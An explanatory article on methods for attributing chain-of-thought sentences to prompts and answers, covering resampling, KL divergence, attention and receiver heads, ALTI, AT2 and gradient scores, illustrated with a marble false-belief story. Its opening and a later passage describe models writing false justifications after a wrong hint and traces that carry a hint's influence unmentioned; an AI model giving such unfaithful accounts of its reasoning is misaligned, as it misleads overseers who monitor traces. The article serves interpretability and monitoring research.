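# Attributing chain-of-thought sentences to the input and to the final answer

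## The links between an input, a reasoning step and an answer

Chain-of-thought attribution methods measure what each sentence of a language model's written reasoning depends on, and how much the model's answer depends on that sentence. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning trace, or chain of thought, can run to thousands of words. People read traces to learn how a model reached its answer, and safety researchers use them to watch for misbehaviour. But a sentence that looks like a premise of the answer may have had no influence on it. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which models received a wrong hint and then wrote long, false justifications for their answers.

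A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Each time, it takes the prompt and everything it has written so far as input and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure then draws one token from that distribution and appends it to the text. Each sentence the model writes therefore becomes part of the input for everything it writes afterward.

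Three kinds of link follow from this. A piece of the prompt (an input span) can influence a step, which here means one sentence of the trace unless a study divides the trace differently. A step can influence a later step, and a step can influence the answer. A short false-belief story, of the kind psychologists use to test whether children can keep track of what another person knows, has all of them. The prompt contains three sentences and a question:

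- x1: Sally puts the marble in the basket.
- x2: Sally leaves the room.
- x3: Anne moves the marble to the box.
- Question: Where will Sally look for the marble?

The model writes three steps and an answer:

- s1: Sally put the marble in the basket.
- s2: Anne moved it to the box while Sally was away.
- s3: So Sally still thinks it is in the basket.
- Answer: basket.

Step s1 restates x1, and s2 merges x2 with x3. Step s3 draws on both earlier steps and adds a claim about Sally's belief, which the answer repeats. A reader can see these links in the text, but the model's computation may not have followed them. It could have taken "basket" in s3 directly from x1 without using s1. The model could also have been trained on so many stories of this type that it names the first container whatever the details. In that case s3 would not be grounded, meaning that its content would stay the same when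 the facts that support it changed.

### Log-probability and KL divergence

Every attribution score needs a target, the quantity whose change counts as influence. One common target is the log-probability of a sentence that the model wrote. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier text in view, so its logarithm is a sum:

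log P(s3 | x, s1, s2) = log P("So" | x, s1, s2) + log P("Sally" | x, s1, s2, "So") + …

A token with probability 1 contributes 0, and an unlikely token contributes a large negative number. Wei and colleagues average over the tokens instead of summing, because a sum would make long sentences look improbable just for their length.

Suppose that "still" in s3 has a probability of 0.4 after the full text and 0.1 when s2 is missing, because without s2 the trace contains no event that Sally could "still" be unaware of. The natural logarithm of the probability then drops by 1.39, from −0.92 to −2.30. If the other eight words hardly change, the mean over the nine words drops by only 0.15. "Basket" may well be one of the words that hardly change, because the model computes its probability after reading "So Sally still thinks it is in the", which already makes "basket" easy to predict. A small score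 for the sentence can therefore hide a large effect on one word, and that word may not be the one a reader cares about.

The other common target is a whole distribution, such as the distribution of final answers. The trace on record is only one draw from what the model might have written. As Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Branches*, put it, the text up to a given sentence defines a probability distribution over the rest. Researchers estimate that distribution by sampling many complete continuations, called rollouts, from the same point. They then need a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

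D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)], with the sum running over all possible answers a.

Suppose 90 of 100 rollouts end in "basket" and 10 in "box" when the model continues from s2, but the split is 60 to 40 when a sentence with a different meaning replaces s2. With the 60–40 distribution as P and the 90–10 distribution as Q, the divergence is 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. The order matters, because swapping P and Q gives 0.23. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) use the same order in *Thought Anchors*, with the distribution without the original sentence first. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, so a sentence that makes the right answer more likely can have the same score as one that makes it less likely. It is infinite if an answer appears under P but never under Q. This will happen often with 100 rollouts, so anyone working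 from raw counts has to smooth them.

KL divergence also applies to single tokens. To measure how one sentence affects a later one, Bogdan and colleagues compare the model's full next-token distributions at each position of the later sentence. Wei and colleagues compare only the log-probability of the token that appears at each position. Unlike log-probability, KL divergence also captures shifts in probability among the tokens that the model didn't write.

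### Direct and total effect

The direct effect of a piece of text is its influence on a later piece while all the text between them stays fixed. If someone deletes s2, leaves s3 in place and has the model answer, the last thing the model reads is that Sally still thinks the marble is in the basket, so the probability of "basket" might slip from 0.98 to 0.97. The total effect also includes changes to the text in between. If someone deletes s2 and has the model write everything after it afresh, the model might never write s3, and "basket" might fall from 90 rollouts in 100 to 60. In this example, s2 has a large effect on the answer, and nearly all of it passes through s3.

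The distinction is much older than language models. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), which applies it to the actions of AI agents, takes its definition of the direct effect from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and credits the idea to the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland. The definition changes one action and keeps every later action as it was in the recorded run. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the mediated effect, which is the part that passes through later steps. In an artificial chain with known effects, the opening step had a total effect of 0.5, of which 0.25 was mediated. The subtraction is only meaningful if both effects start from the same baseline. In the marble story they do not, because the 0.98 comes from a text that includes s3 and the 90 in 100 comes from rollouts in which the model could write something else.

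Neighbours such as s2 and s3 have no text between them to hold fixed, so the two effects differ only through the wording of s3 itself. The difference grows with distance and can be large for links that start in the prompt. If someone deletes x1, the story's opening sentence, from the prompt but keeps s1, the trace still includes the information that Sally put the marble in the basket, and s3 remains about as probable as before. A person who saw only this direct effect would conclude that s3 does not depend on x1, although the model might never have written s1 without x1. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes the same pattern in models that reason about images. The model incorporates visual evidence into its reasoning tokens, and methods that trace only direct or nearly direct contributions then credit those tokens and give little credit to the image.

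The prompt can also influence the answer without passing through the trace. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) separates this direct effect from the indirect effect, which passes through the trace, in cases where the trace never mentions a hint in the prompt. Adding the hint while holding the trace fixed gives the direct effect. A trace may carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint, and reading the trace alone would not reveal that influence.

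So three different measurements of how much s2 matters can all be correct: a drop of 0.15 in the mean log-probability of s3, a drop of 0.01 in the probability of "basket", and a divergence of 0.31 between two sets of rollouts. The result also depends on whether s2 is deleted or replaced. If s2 is deleted, the model can still work out from the prompt that Sally was away. Replacing s2 with "Anne moved it to the box while Sally watched" puts a false statement in the trace, and the answer could change to "box".

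The choice of measurement depends on what one wants to explain. Wei and colleagues focus on the particular trace that a user has seen, and call this local causality. Their method takes little compute because it needs only forward passes, in which the model processes existing text and outputs probabilities without generating anything new. Resampling takes far more compute, but it describes what the model tends to do from a given point, which is better evidence of whether the model would have reached the same answer anyway.

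### Sentences, tokens and paragraphs

These definitions don't require the unit to be a sentence, and Wei and colleagues let the user choose. In an Alignment Forum post about the *Thought Anchors* work, Bogdan and Macar favor sentences because there are 10 to 30 times fewer of them than tokens and because one sentence often states a single proposition. The reduction is even larger when the aim is to score every pair. A trace of 4,200 tokens has almost nine million pairs of tokens, while its roughly 144 sentences make about ten thousand pairs.

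A single score for a sentence can hide opposing effects within it, though. In s2, "box" names the wrong answer and probably pushes the model towards it, while "away" pushes the other way, so the sentence's score could come out near zero. Scoring single tokens would separate the two effects, but removing "away" leaves "while Sally was", and a model's reaction to broken text is hard to interpret. Scoring paragraphs would treat the whole marble trace as one unit, which makes it impossible to test whether s3 depends on s2.

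Many studies nevertheless divide traces into paragraphs. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that the vast majority of work on traces places a boundary at every blank line. A language model can divide the trace instead, but its boundaries vary between runs and it sometimes alters the text. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) cuts at transition words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". *TRACES* (2026) surveys such schemes and finds no consensus on what a reasoning step is. It objects to using sentences as steps because a step in mathematics often takes several sentences.

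*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) sorts pieces of reasoning traces by the kind of mental process they express. In a sample of 100 traces, 73.2% of paragraphs contained exactly one kind. Splitting the same traces into sentences raised that share to 89.0%, but it also raised the number of units per trace from 111.7 to 182.3. The paper uses paragraphs as a practical compromise, which is reasonable for labelling. Mixed segments are a bigger problem for attribution, because a score for a segment that contains both a plan and a calculation cannot be assigned to either.

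The best unit may also depend on the method. *Tokengeist* (2026) compared scoring words with scoring sentences as sources in conversations between users and AI agents. Scores that average a model's attention weights (the numbers that govern how much each token draws on earlier ones) did better with sentences, probably because attention concentrates on punctuation and averaging over a sentence smooths out the spikes. AttnTrace, another attention-based method, did better with words, and on one benchmark found a markedly larger share of the true sources that way. The tests were small, with 20 conversations and one model. Still, when two methods are compared at only one unit size, the result may partly reflect the choice of unit.

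### The Thought Anchors traces

Much of the evidence on sentence-level attribution comes from one small collection of traces that Bogdan and colleagues made for *Thought Anchors*. Their main model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and picked ten hard problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each, they generated one trace with a correct answer and one with an incorrect answer. The 20 traces average 144.2 sentences and 4,208 tokens. The analysis leaves out the part of each trace after more than 98% of rollouts give the same answer. The team repeated parts of the work with the same ten problems on a smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

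The selection of problems affects what one can infer from these traces. On a problem that the model solves about half the time, a single sentence can change the outcome. On an easy problem, nearly every rollout reaches the same answer, so almost any sentence will appear unimportant to the answer, even if later steps depend heavily on it.

Bogdan and colleagues also sorted the sentences by function, adapting a scheme by Constantin Venhoff and colleagues. OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned the labels.

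| Category | What the sentence does | Example, for the area of a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Parses or rephrases the problem | Restating that the radius is 5 cm |
| Plan generation | States or chooses a course of action | Deciding to use the area formula |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact, formula or detail of the problem | Recalling that the area is πr² |
| Active computation | Calculates or manipulates towards the answer | Working out π × 5² = 25π |
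| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt, re-evaluates or backtracks | Suspecting an earlier mistake |
| Result consolidation | Gathers or summarises intermediate results | Stating the area in square centimetres |
| Self checking | Verifies an earlier step | Redoing the multiplication |
| Final answer emission | States the final answer | Giving 25π as the answer |

Active computation is the largest category at 32.7% of sentences, followed by fact retrieval (20.1%), plan generation (15.5%) and uncertainty management (14.0%). Problem setup and final answer emission are rare, at 2.4% and 0.7%. A simple classifier trained only on the model's internal activations recovered the labels fairly well, with an average score (macro-F1) of 0.71 out of 1. This is modest support for the labeling scheme, because activations also encode wording and the classifier could be detecting openers like "Wait".

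The categories suit mathematics better than stories. In the marble trace, s1 and s2 would count as fact retrieval, but s3 infers a belief, and no category clearly fits that. The nearest are active computation and result consolidation. The trace also contains no planning or doubt, the two functions that *Thought Anchors* reports as having the most influence on the answer.

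## Reading attention weights

Attention weights are the cheapest source of attribution scores, because the model computes them anyway while it writes.

A language model represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer. Every layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head computes a query vector q for the current token, and a key vector k and a value vector v for that token and each one before it. The weight on token j depends on how well its key matches the query:

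a_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q · k_i / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key, and the sum runs over the current token and all earlier ones. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results. When the model is about to write the last word of s3 in the marble story, one head might place a weight of 0.5 on "basket" in s1, 0.3 on "basket" in x1 and a total of 0.2 on the other tokens.

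The main *Thought Anchors* model has 48 layers with 40 attention heads each, or 1,920 in total. Each head produces one weight for every pair of tokens, which makes about 17 billion weights for a trace of average length. Comparing sentences requires averaging these weights into far fewer numbers, and each way of averaging loses some information.

### Averaging into a sentence table

Bogdan and colleagues build one table for each head and trace. Each row stands for a later sentence and each column for an earlier one. Each cell holds the mean attention weight over all pairs of tokens from the two sentences.

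The mean doesn't show how the weights are distributed across word pairs. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) maps attention patterns in the model Qwen3-8B, including a copying pattern in which the tokens of a repeated phrase attend to the originals. Suppose a head does this while the model writes s1, "Sally put the marble in the basket", and each of the seven words places a weight of 0.7 on its counterpart in x1. The other 42 of the 49 word pairs have a weight of 0, so the mean is 0.1. The mean would also be 0.1 if every word of s1 placed a weight of 0.1 on every word of x1, so the table can't distinguish word-by-word copying from an even spread over the whole sentence.

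Some studies sum the weights over the earlier sentence instead, which favours long sentences. A sentence of twenty tokens at 0.01 each gets 0.2, while one of five tokens at 0.03 each gets 0.15, even though the short sentence has the higher mean. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), a study of distilled R1 models, warns that the total attention from the answer to the reasoning may be large just because the reasoning is long. The study also found that in some heads, attention moves forward along the trace as the model writes its answer. Averaging the weights over the whole answer would hide this movement, which is evidence that different parts of the answer draw on different steps.

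Averaging attention over heads mixes heads with different functions. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) therefore keeps only the heads that carry most of the attention to the letters in its task, 15 in each Qwen model and 17 in each Gemma model. It selects them using separate conversations, so chance patterns in the test data cannot influence the choice. *ATTNPO* (2026) scores each step separately for every head while the model writes its final answer, to look for heads that attend to essential steps but not to redundant ones.

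Without such a selection, average attention may mostly measure the distance between sentences. In a five-day project in 2026, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz repeated parts of *Thought Anchors* on synthetic court cases. Average attention went mainly to recent sentences, and most of the sentences that mattered for the verdict under resampling received below-average attention. The project was small, and the researchers suspect that averaging over tokens obscured finer patterns.

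Attention weights are also harder to interpret in later layers, because the vector at a token's position gradually comes to represent more than that token. In the first layer, the vector for "box" in x3 encodes little more than the word. Many layers later it may also encode who moved the marble and whether Sally was there, and a weight on "box" is then a weight on that mixture. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) gives this as the reason attention in a single layer does not match the importance of the input words. The paper also cites evidence that the mixing is limited. In BERT, an older model that reads text but does not write it, a token's own vector outweighs what attention adds.

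### Receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues keep the heads separate and look for "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few sentences. For each head, they take the mean of each column of the sentence table to get the average attention a sentence receives from later sentences. They include only pairs at least four sentences apart, because they are interested in distant connections and nearby sentences attend to each other anyway. The marble trace is too short for this method, since no two of its steps are four apart.

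Each head now has one score per sentence, and the team uses kurtosis to measure how unequal those scores are. They subtract the average from each score, divide by the standard deviation, raise the result to the fourth power and take the mean. The fourth power makes a few extreme values count heavily. If one sentence in 100 received all the attention, the kurtosis would be about 98. If ten sentences shared it equally, it would be about 8. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The team then averages each head's kurtosis over the 20 traces to get a single number per head.

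Kurtosis does not measure the amount of attention, since halving all of a head's scores leaves their kurtosis unchanged. A head that places nearly all its weight on the last few words could still rank as a receiver head if the small remainder always went to the same distant sentence.

Which heads act as receiver heads is fairly consistent across problems. When Bogdan and colleagues split the problems in half, the heads' kurtosis scores on the two halves correlated at r = .67. Receiver heads also tend to focus on the same sentences. Among the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis, the average correlation between two heads' sentence scores was .60. But the average for randomly selected heads was .45, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

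Some of a sentence's score may come from its position. Attention weights add up to 1, so a sentence late in the trace shares them with more earlier sentences, which lowers its score. It is also closer, on average, to the sentences that come after it, which raises its score. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign in exploratory checks that position invalidates their results, but their only correction for it is the four-sentence gap.

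The receiver heads attend most to sentences that state plans, express doubt or check earlier work, and they attend little to calculations. In a trace where the model works out how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has, the high-scoring sentences start a computation or state a key conclusion. They divide the trace into recognisable stages, such as converting the number to decimal and then checking the result. The same sentence types scored highest in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but the team used the top 64 heads there because the differences were more pronounced than with fewer heads, which makes the replication a little less convincing.

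Other findings carried over less well from the Qwen model to the Llama model. Receiver heads are more common in late layers of the Qwen model, but Bogdan and colleagues saw no such trend in the Llama model. JeaniceK and colleagues, using legal text, found them mostly in later layers of that Llama model. When the Qwen reasoning model and its base version, which had no reasoning training, read the same traces, the reasoning model's receiver heads gave the top-ranked sentences 1.8 times as much attention as the base version's. The Llama model showed no such difference, so it is too early to conclude that reasoning training produces receiver heads.

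To test whether the receiver heads matter for solving problems, the team disabled them in the Qwen model and ran it 16 times on each of 32 mathematics problems. As a control, they disabled the same number of other heads in the same layers. The intact model answered 64.1% correctly. Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. With 256 disabled, accuracy was 48.8% without the receiver heads and 52.7% without the control heads. The gap became clear at 512 heads, more than a quarter of the model's heads, where accuracy was 27.7% without the receiver heads and 37.3% without the control heads (p = .02).

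Receiver heads therefore seem to matter somewhat more than other heads. Disabling a head removes everything it does, so the experiment does not show whether receiver heads matter because of the sentences they single out. A receiver-head score also cannot link one particular step to another, because it averages over all later sentences. The scores correlate only weakly with the effects measured by resampling.

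### Why a weight is not a contribution

A table of weights leaves out the value vectors, which carry the information that a head moves. Suppose a head places a weight of 0.6 on one token and 0.4 on another, and their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 1. The contributions then have lengths 0.06 and 0.4, so the token with the smaller weight contributes more than six times as much, but a heatmap of attention would highlight the other one. Such cases can arise because the weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, and a head can place its weight on a token with a short value vector with little effect.

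Multiplying the weight by the length of the value vector is an improvement, but Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons why length can still mislead. Contributions may point in different directions, so that a long one adds little to the result or cancels part of it. Transformer vectors also have a few entries with very large values, and these dominate any length based on squares. Their method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), instead measures how close each contribution z lies to the total y:

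proximity(z, y) = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁)

The notation ‖y‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of the entries of y. Dividing each proximity by the total gives shares that add up to 1.

In a version of the two-token example with two-entry vectors, the layer carries forward the current token's own vector, say (1, 0), and adds (0, 0.06) from the first token and (0.4, 0) from the second. The total is (1.4, 0.06), whose size is 1.46. Subtracting the second token's contribution would reduce the size to 1.06, so its proximity is 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.06 for the first token. If the second token contributes (−0.4, 0) instead, the total is (0.6, 0.06), whose size is 0.66. Subtracting that contribution would raise the size to 1.06, so the formula gives a proximity of 0, although the token removed 40% of the first entry. A word that mainly weakens something already in the vector, such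 as an assumption that Sally saw the marble move, could therefore go unnoticed.

ALTI then combines the layers by multiplying the contributions along each path and adding up the paths. If a token takes 0.3 of its vector from a second token, which took 0.5 of its own from a third in the layer below, that path contributes 0.15. An older method, attention rollout, does the same with raw attention weights and assumes that attention and the token's own vector always count equally. In tests on BERT and two related models, removing the words that ALTI ranked highest lowered the predicted probability more than removing the words that gradient methods ranked highest. Those models classify sentences or fill in a missing verb, which are very different tasks from writing a reasoning trace.

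*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) applies the proximity formula to models that generate text. Unlike ALTI, it includes the feed-forward blocks, which transform each token's vector separately. The procedure starts from the vector that predicts the next token and keeps the incoming connections whose share exceeds a threshold, about 0.03 in the tests on GPT-2. It then repeats this for each vector those connections come from, until it reaches the input. The whole procedure needs only one forward pass.

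One test used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The routes included the heads that researchers had previously found by patching, which swaps internal activations between two prompts and reruns the model. The routes also included heads that contribute to almost any prediction, such as heads that attend to the previous token, but comparing the routes with those for a contrasting sentence filtered these heads out. Computing the routes for 50 examples took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching search.

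*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles a whole step by adding up the vectors of all its tokens and computing proximity to the sum. A source token's value vector is the same whichever later token attends to it, so the method can add up the weights first and do the slow calculation once. The amount of computation therefore no longer grows with the length of the step. The paper also extends the method to several hops through the reasoning.

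All these value-weighted measures treat the attention weights as fixed. Just before the model writes the last word of s3, "Sally" may be the reason a head attends to "basket" rather than "box", because "Sally" helps shape the query. The proximity formula counts what the head retrieved from "basket" but omits the effect of "Sally" on where the head attends.

### Learning how much to trust each head

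Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, ignore the value vectors and learn from data which heads are informative. In one example, they ask Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, for the length of a football player's shortest field goal. While the model writes a sentence listing the three distances, head 4 in layer 19 attends to exactly those numbers in the match report. Two other heads attend to unrelated words, and the average over all heads is highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

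Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient θ_h and scores a source s as

score(s) = Σ_h θ_h A_h(s)

where A_h(s) is the total weight that head h places on the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the target sentence. To find the coefficients, the team took 2,000 training examples and made 32 random removals in each, dropping every source with probability one half by masking attention to it. They recorded the probability that the model then gave to its original sentence. The training adjusts the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining text track those probabilities as closely as possible. This takes about 64,000 forward passes, but only once per model. Scoring a new example afterward takes less than half the time of a single forward pass.

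AT2 predicted the effects of removal better than averaged attention and a gradient method did, and came close to methods that make many new removals for each example. Its advantage over averaged attention was largest where averaging failed badly, as with Phi-3.5-mini. Averaging works tolerably for some models, but there is no obvious way to tell which ones without removal data.

AT2 also performed well on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, where Cohen-Wang and colleagues traced sentences of the final response back to the model's reasoning and to the prompt. They did not test links between steps or from a step to the prompt, although the formula would apply to both. Because removal supplies both the training data and the test, a high score means that AT2 approximates removal with less compute and has the same faults. The model also answered questions better when the team used AT2 to discard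 irrelevant passages from the prompt, and this result avoids the circularity of training and testing on removal.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses similar features for models that reason about images, with one average attention weight per head for each image region. It collects these features only from samples that the model answered correctly, so its estimates may be less reliable for faulty reasoning, which is often what people most want to trace.

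### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were already arguing about what attention weights can explain before models wrote long reasoning traces. Most of the dispute concerned recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and then use one attention layer to combine the results into a prediction. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied text classifiers and question-answering models in *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that attention weights correlated poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out single words, two measures that agreed well with each other. They also shuffled the attention weights in trained models, then searched for the most different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They often found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction, and concluded that the original weights could not be the explanation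 of the prediction.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked only whether weights show what matters to the attention layer itself. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and ran the classifier again. On four datasets of reviews and questions, 84% to 90% of decisions stayed the same both when they removed the highest weight and when they removed a random one. They also removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. For 10 of 16 models, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention in more than half the texts. Ranking by attention still needed fewer removals than a random order, and they called attention a noisy predictor of importance.

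Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the replaced weights. A trained model computes its weights with parameters learned along with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace invented new weights for each text separately, without showing that any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained models with all weights fixed to be equal. On news topics the score (F1, out of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention contributed little there and the dataset could not settle whether attention explains predictions. On diabetes diagnoses the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary when no one deliberately changes them. The weights varied a lot on some of the diabetes data, which made the invented weights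 look less remarkable.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to make the same predictions with different weights. This worked, but the weights differed less than the invented ones for a similar change in the predictions. To compare the original and adversarial weights, they passed each set to a simpler model that processes every word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial weights. One medical dataset, on anaemia, showed no such difference, but the original weights had generally captured something about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide an explanation, though not the only one, and agreed that researchers looking for a single faithful account should be cautious.

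The criticism led to better methods. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several, including measures that account for the size of the value vectors. It also reports that Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova asked why anyone should rely on attention when direct measures of importance exist. One reason to use it for long traces is that reading the weights takes almost no extra compute, while removal needs a new pass for every sentence.

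The 2019 experiments do not transfer directly to reasoning models, which have attention in every layer and add further processing between the layers. The AT2 results on R1-Qwen-7B show that attention weights can predict the effect of removing a sentence if removal data is used to determine which heads matter. This supports both Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that trained weights contain real information and the warning against interpreting them directly. The receiver-head experiments found that heads which narrow their attention are somewhat more important for accuracy, but they did not show that a highly attended sentence caused a later one.

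### Attention from s2 to the story

High attention from s2 ("Anne moved it to the box while Sally was away") to both x2 ("Sally leaves the room") and x3 ("Anne moves the marble to the box") would show that some heads retrieved vectors from both sentences while the model wrote s2. Token-level weights would be more informative. If the model attended to "leaves" just before writing "away" and to "box" in x3 just before writing "box", the weights would fit a reader's account of where s2 came from.

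It would still be unclear what the heads retrieved. A head may attend to x2 only to retrieve the name "Sally", or the value vectors there may be so short that they change nothing. Low attention to x2 would be just as hard to interpret. Since x3 comes after x2, the vectors at its tokens can already include the fact that Sally has left, and the model could get the answer "away" from those vectors. The table would then credit x3 with information that came from x2.

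Attention weights also can't establish whether s2 is grounded. If x2 said "Sally stays in the room", the heads might attend to it just as strongly, and a model that had seen many such stories might still write "away". *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) documents a comparable case, in which models were instructed not to use a particular word. Where the models were strongly inclined to use the word, attention to the instruction was nearly the same whether they failed or succeeded. The mention of the word received an average weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and the words "Do not" received 0.006 in both. The paper cautions that a weight is "not a direct indicator of information use". Finding out whether s2 depends on x2 requires an intervention, such as masking attention to x2 or rewriting x2.

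## Gradients and relevance propagation

A gradient measures how fast a target changes when the input changes slightly. It is therefore closer to an intervention than an attention weight is, but it doesn't require editing the text. One backward pass, the computation also used in training, produces the gradients for all earlier tokens at once. On a trace with hundreds of sentences, this takes far less compute than removing them one by one. However, a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it may not accurately predict the effect of removing a whole sentence, which is a large change.

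### Three formulas

Let e_i be the embedding of token i, the learned vector that represents the token before the first layer, and let F be the target, such as the log-probability of s3. The gradient g_i = ∂F/∂e_i is a vector whose entries give the rate at which F changes as each entry of the embedding grows. Researchers turn this vector into a score in three main ways:

- Plain gradient: ‖g_i‖, the length of the gradient vector.
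- Gradient times input: g_i · e_i, the sum of the entry-by-entry products.
- Integrated gradients: (e_i − e′_i) · ∫₀¹ g_i(e′ + α(e − e′)) dα, where e′ is a neutral baseline input and α runs from the baseline to the real input.

Suppose a token has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.3, 0.1). The plain gradient score is √(0.09 + 0.01), or about 0.32, and measures how sensitive the target is to this token. Gradient times input gives 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, which estimates how much the target would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. The estimate would be exact if the model were linear.

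These scores were also among the first that researchers applied to chain-of-thought prompting. *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compared prompts whose worked examples included reasoning with prompts whose examples gave only answers. The team mainly tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on 50 questions from each of four datasets. They marked by hand the words that matter for each question and scored them against the answer token. The reasoning examples lowered the scores of these words on all four datasets. Wu and colleagues suspect that the longer text dilutes the scores. The reasoning examples also made the scores more stable when the team reworded the questions or sampled 20 different outputs. Reasoning did not improve accuracy on most of the tasks at this model size, so the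 study is weak evidence about models that depend on their reasoning.

Two of their four scores were contrastive, meaning that they used the difference between two tokens' logits (the raw scores that the model converts to probabilities), such as "basket" minus "box", rather than the logit of one token. This matters for the marble story because the word "marble" may make both containers more likely than other words. If the target were the logit of "basket" alone, "marble" would receive a high score even if it did not help determine which container Sally will choose.

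### From tokens to sentences

Researchers score a sentence by combining the scores of its tokens, and the method they use determines whether the result has a sign. Suppose that in s2 ("Anne moved it to the box while Sally was away") "box" scores −0.5 for the answer "basket", "away" scores +0.6, and the other words score zero. The signed sum is 0.1, the sum of absolute values is 1.1, and the square root of the sum of squares is 0.78.

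Neither effect is visible in the signed sum. Both contribute to the other two numbers, but those numbers would be the same if both words supported "basket" or both opposed it. An unsigned score therefore can't distinguish a premise of the answer from a distraction that the model overcame. The length of the plain gradient has this problem even for a single token, since a vector's length is never negative.

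### Saturation

Gradients can also fail because the model is very sure of a word. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes saturation as the flattening of a model's output around the input. Let z be the logit of "basket" minus the logit of "box". If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "basket" is

p = sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose removing a span of the prompt lowers z from 4 to −2. The probability falls from 0.982 to 0.119, a drop of about 0.86. The slope of the curve at z = 4 is p(1 − p), or 0.018. Multiplying that slope by the change of 6 in z predicts a drop of 0.11, about one eighth of the actual drop.

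Switching to log-probability makes the error worse. The slope at z = 4 is then 1 − p, which is also 0.018, so the predicted drop is again 0.11. The log-probability actually falls by 2.11. The gradient is small because the evidence for "basket" is so strong that the curve has levelled off. Reasoning traces contain many such words because they often repeat names and facts that earlier text has made easy to predict.

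When a function saturates, its gradient can be exactly zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so a gradient score gives x no credit, although setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Taking z itself as the target removes the flattening at the output, because z is not squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. Functions inside the network can still flatten. The softmax that produces attention weights flattens when one token receives nearly all the weight, and the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks have flat regions.

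### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, which averages the slope over the path from a baseline to the input. In their example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the correct change in output.

In practice, a sum over a few points approximates the integral. On the path from z = −2 to z = 4, five evenly spaced points give an estimated drop of 0.80 and twenty give 0.85, against a true value of 0.86. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Each point needs its own forward and backward pass, so the method takes a lot of compute on long traces.

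The scores satisfy completeness, which means they add up to F(e) − F(e′), the difference between the target at the input and at the baseline. Comparing their sum with this difference shows whether the number of points was large enough. Completeness also means that the scores explain why the target differs from its value at that particular baseline, and another baseline can produce a different ranking.

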